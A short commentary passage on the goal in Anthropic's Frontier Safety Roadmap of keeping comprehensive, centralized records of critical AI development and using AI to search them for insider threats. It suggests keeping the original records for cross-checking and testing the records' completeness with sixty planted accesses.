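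In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims by January 1, 2027 to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for threats, including insiders. Central records are easier to search, but Anthropic should also keep the separate originals so that reviewers can check the central records against them. Its directors could reasonably ask for the results of sixty planted accesses before accepting that the records are comprehensive.
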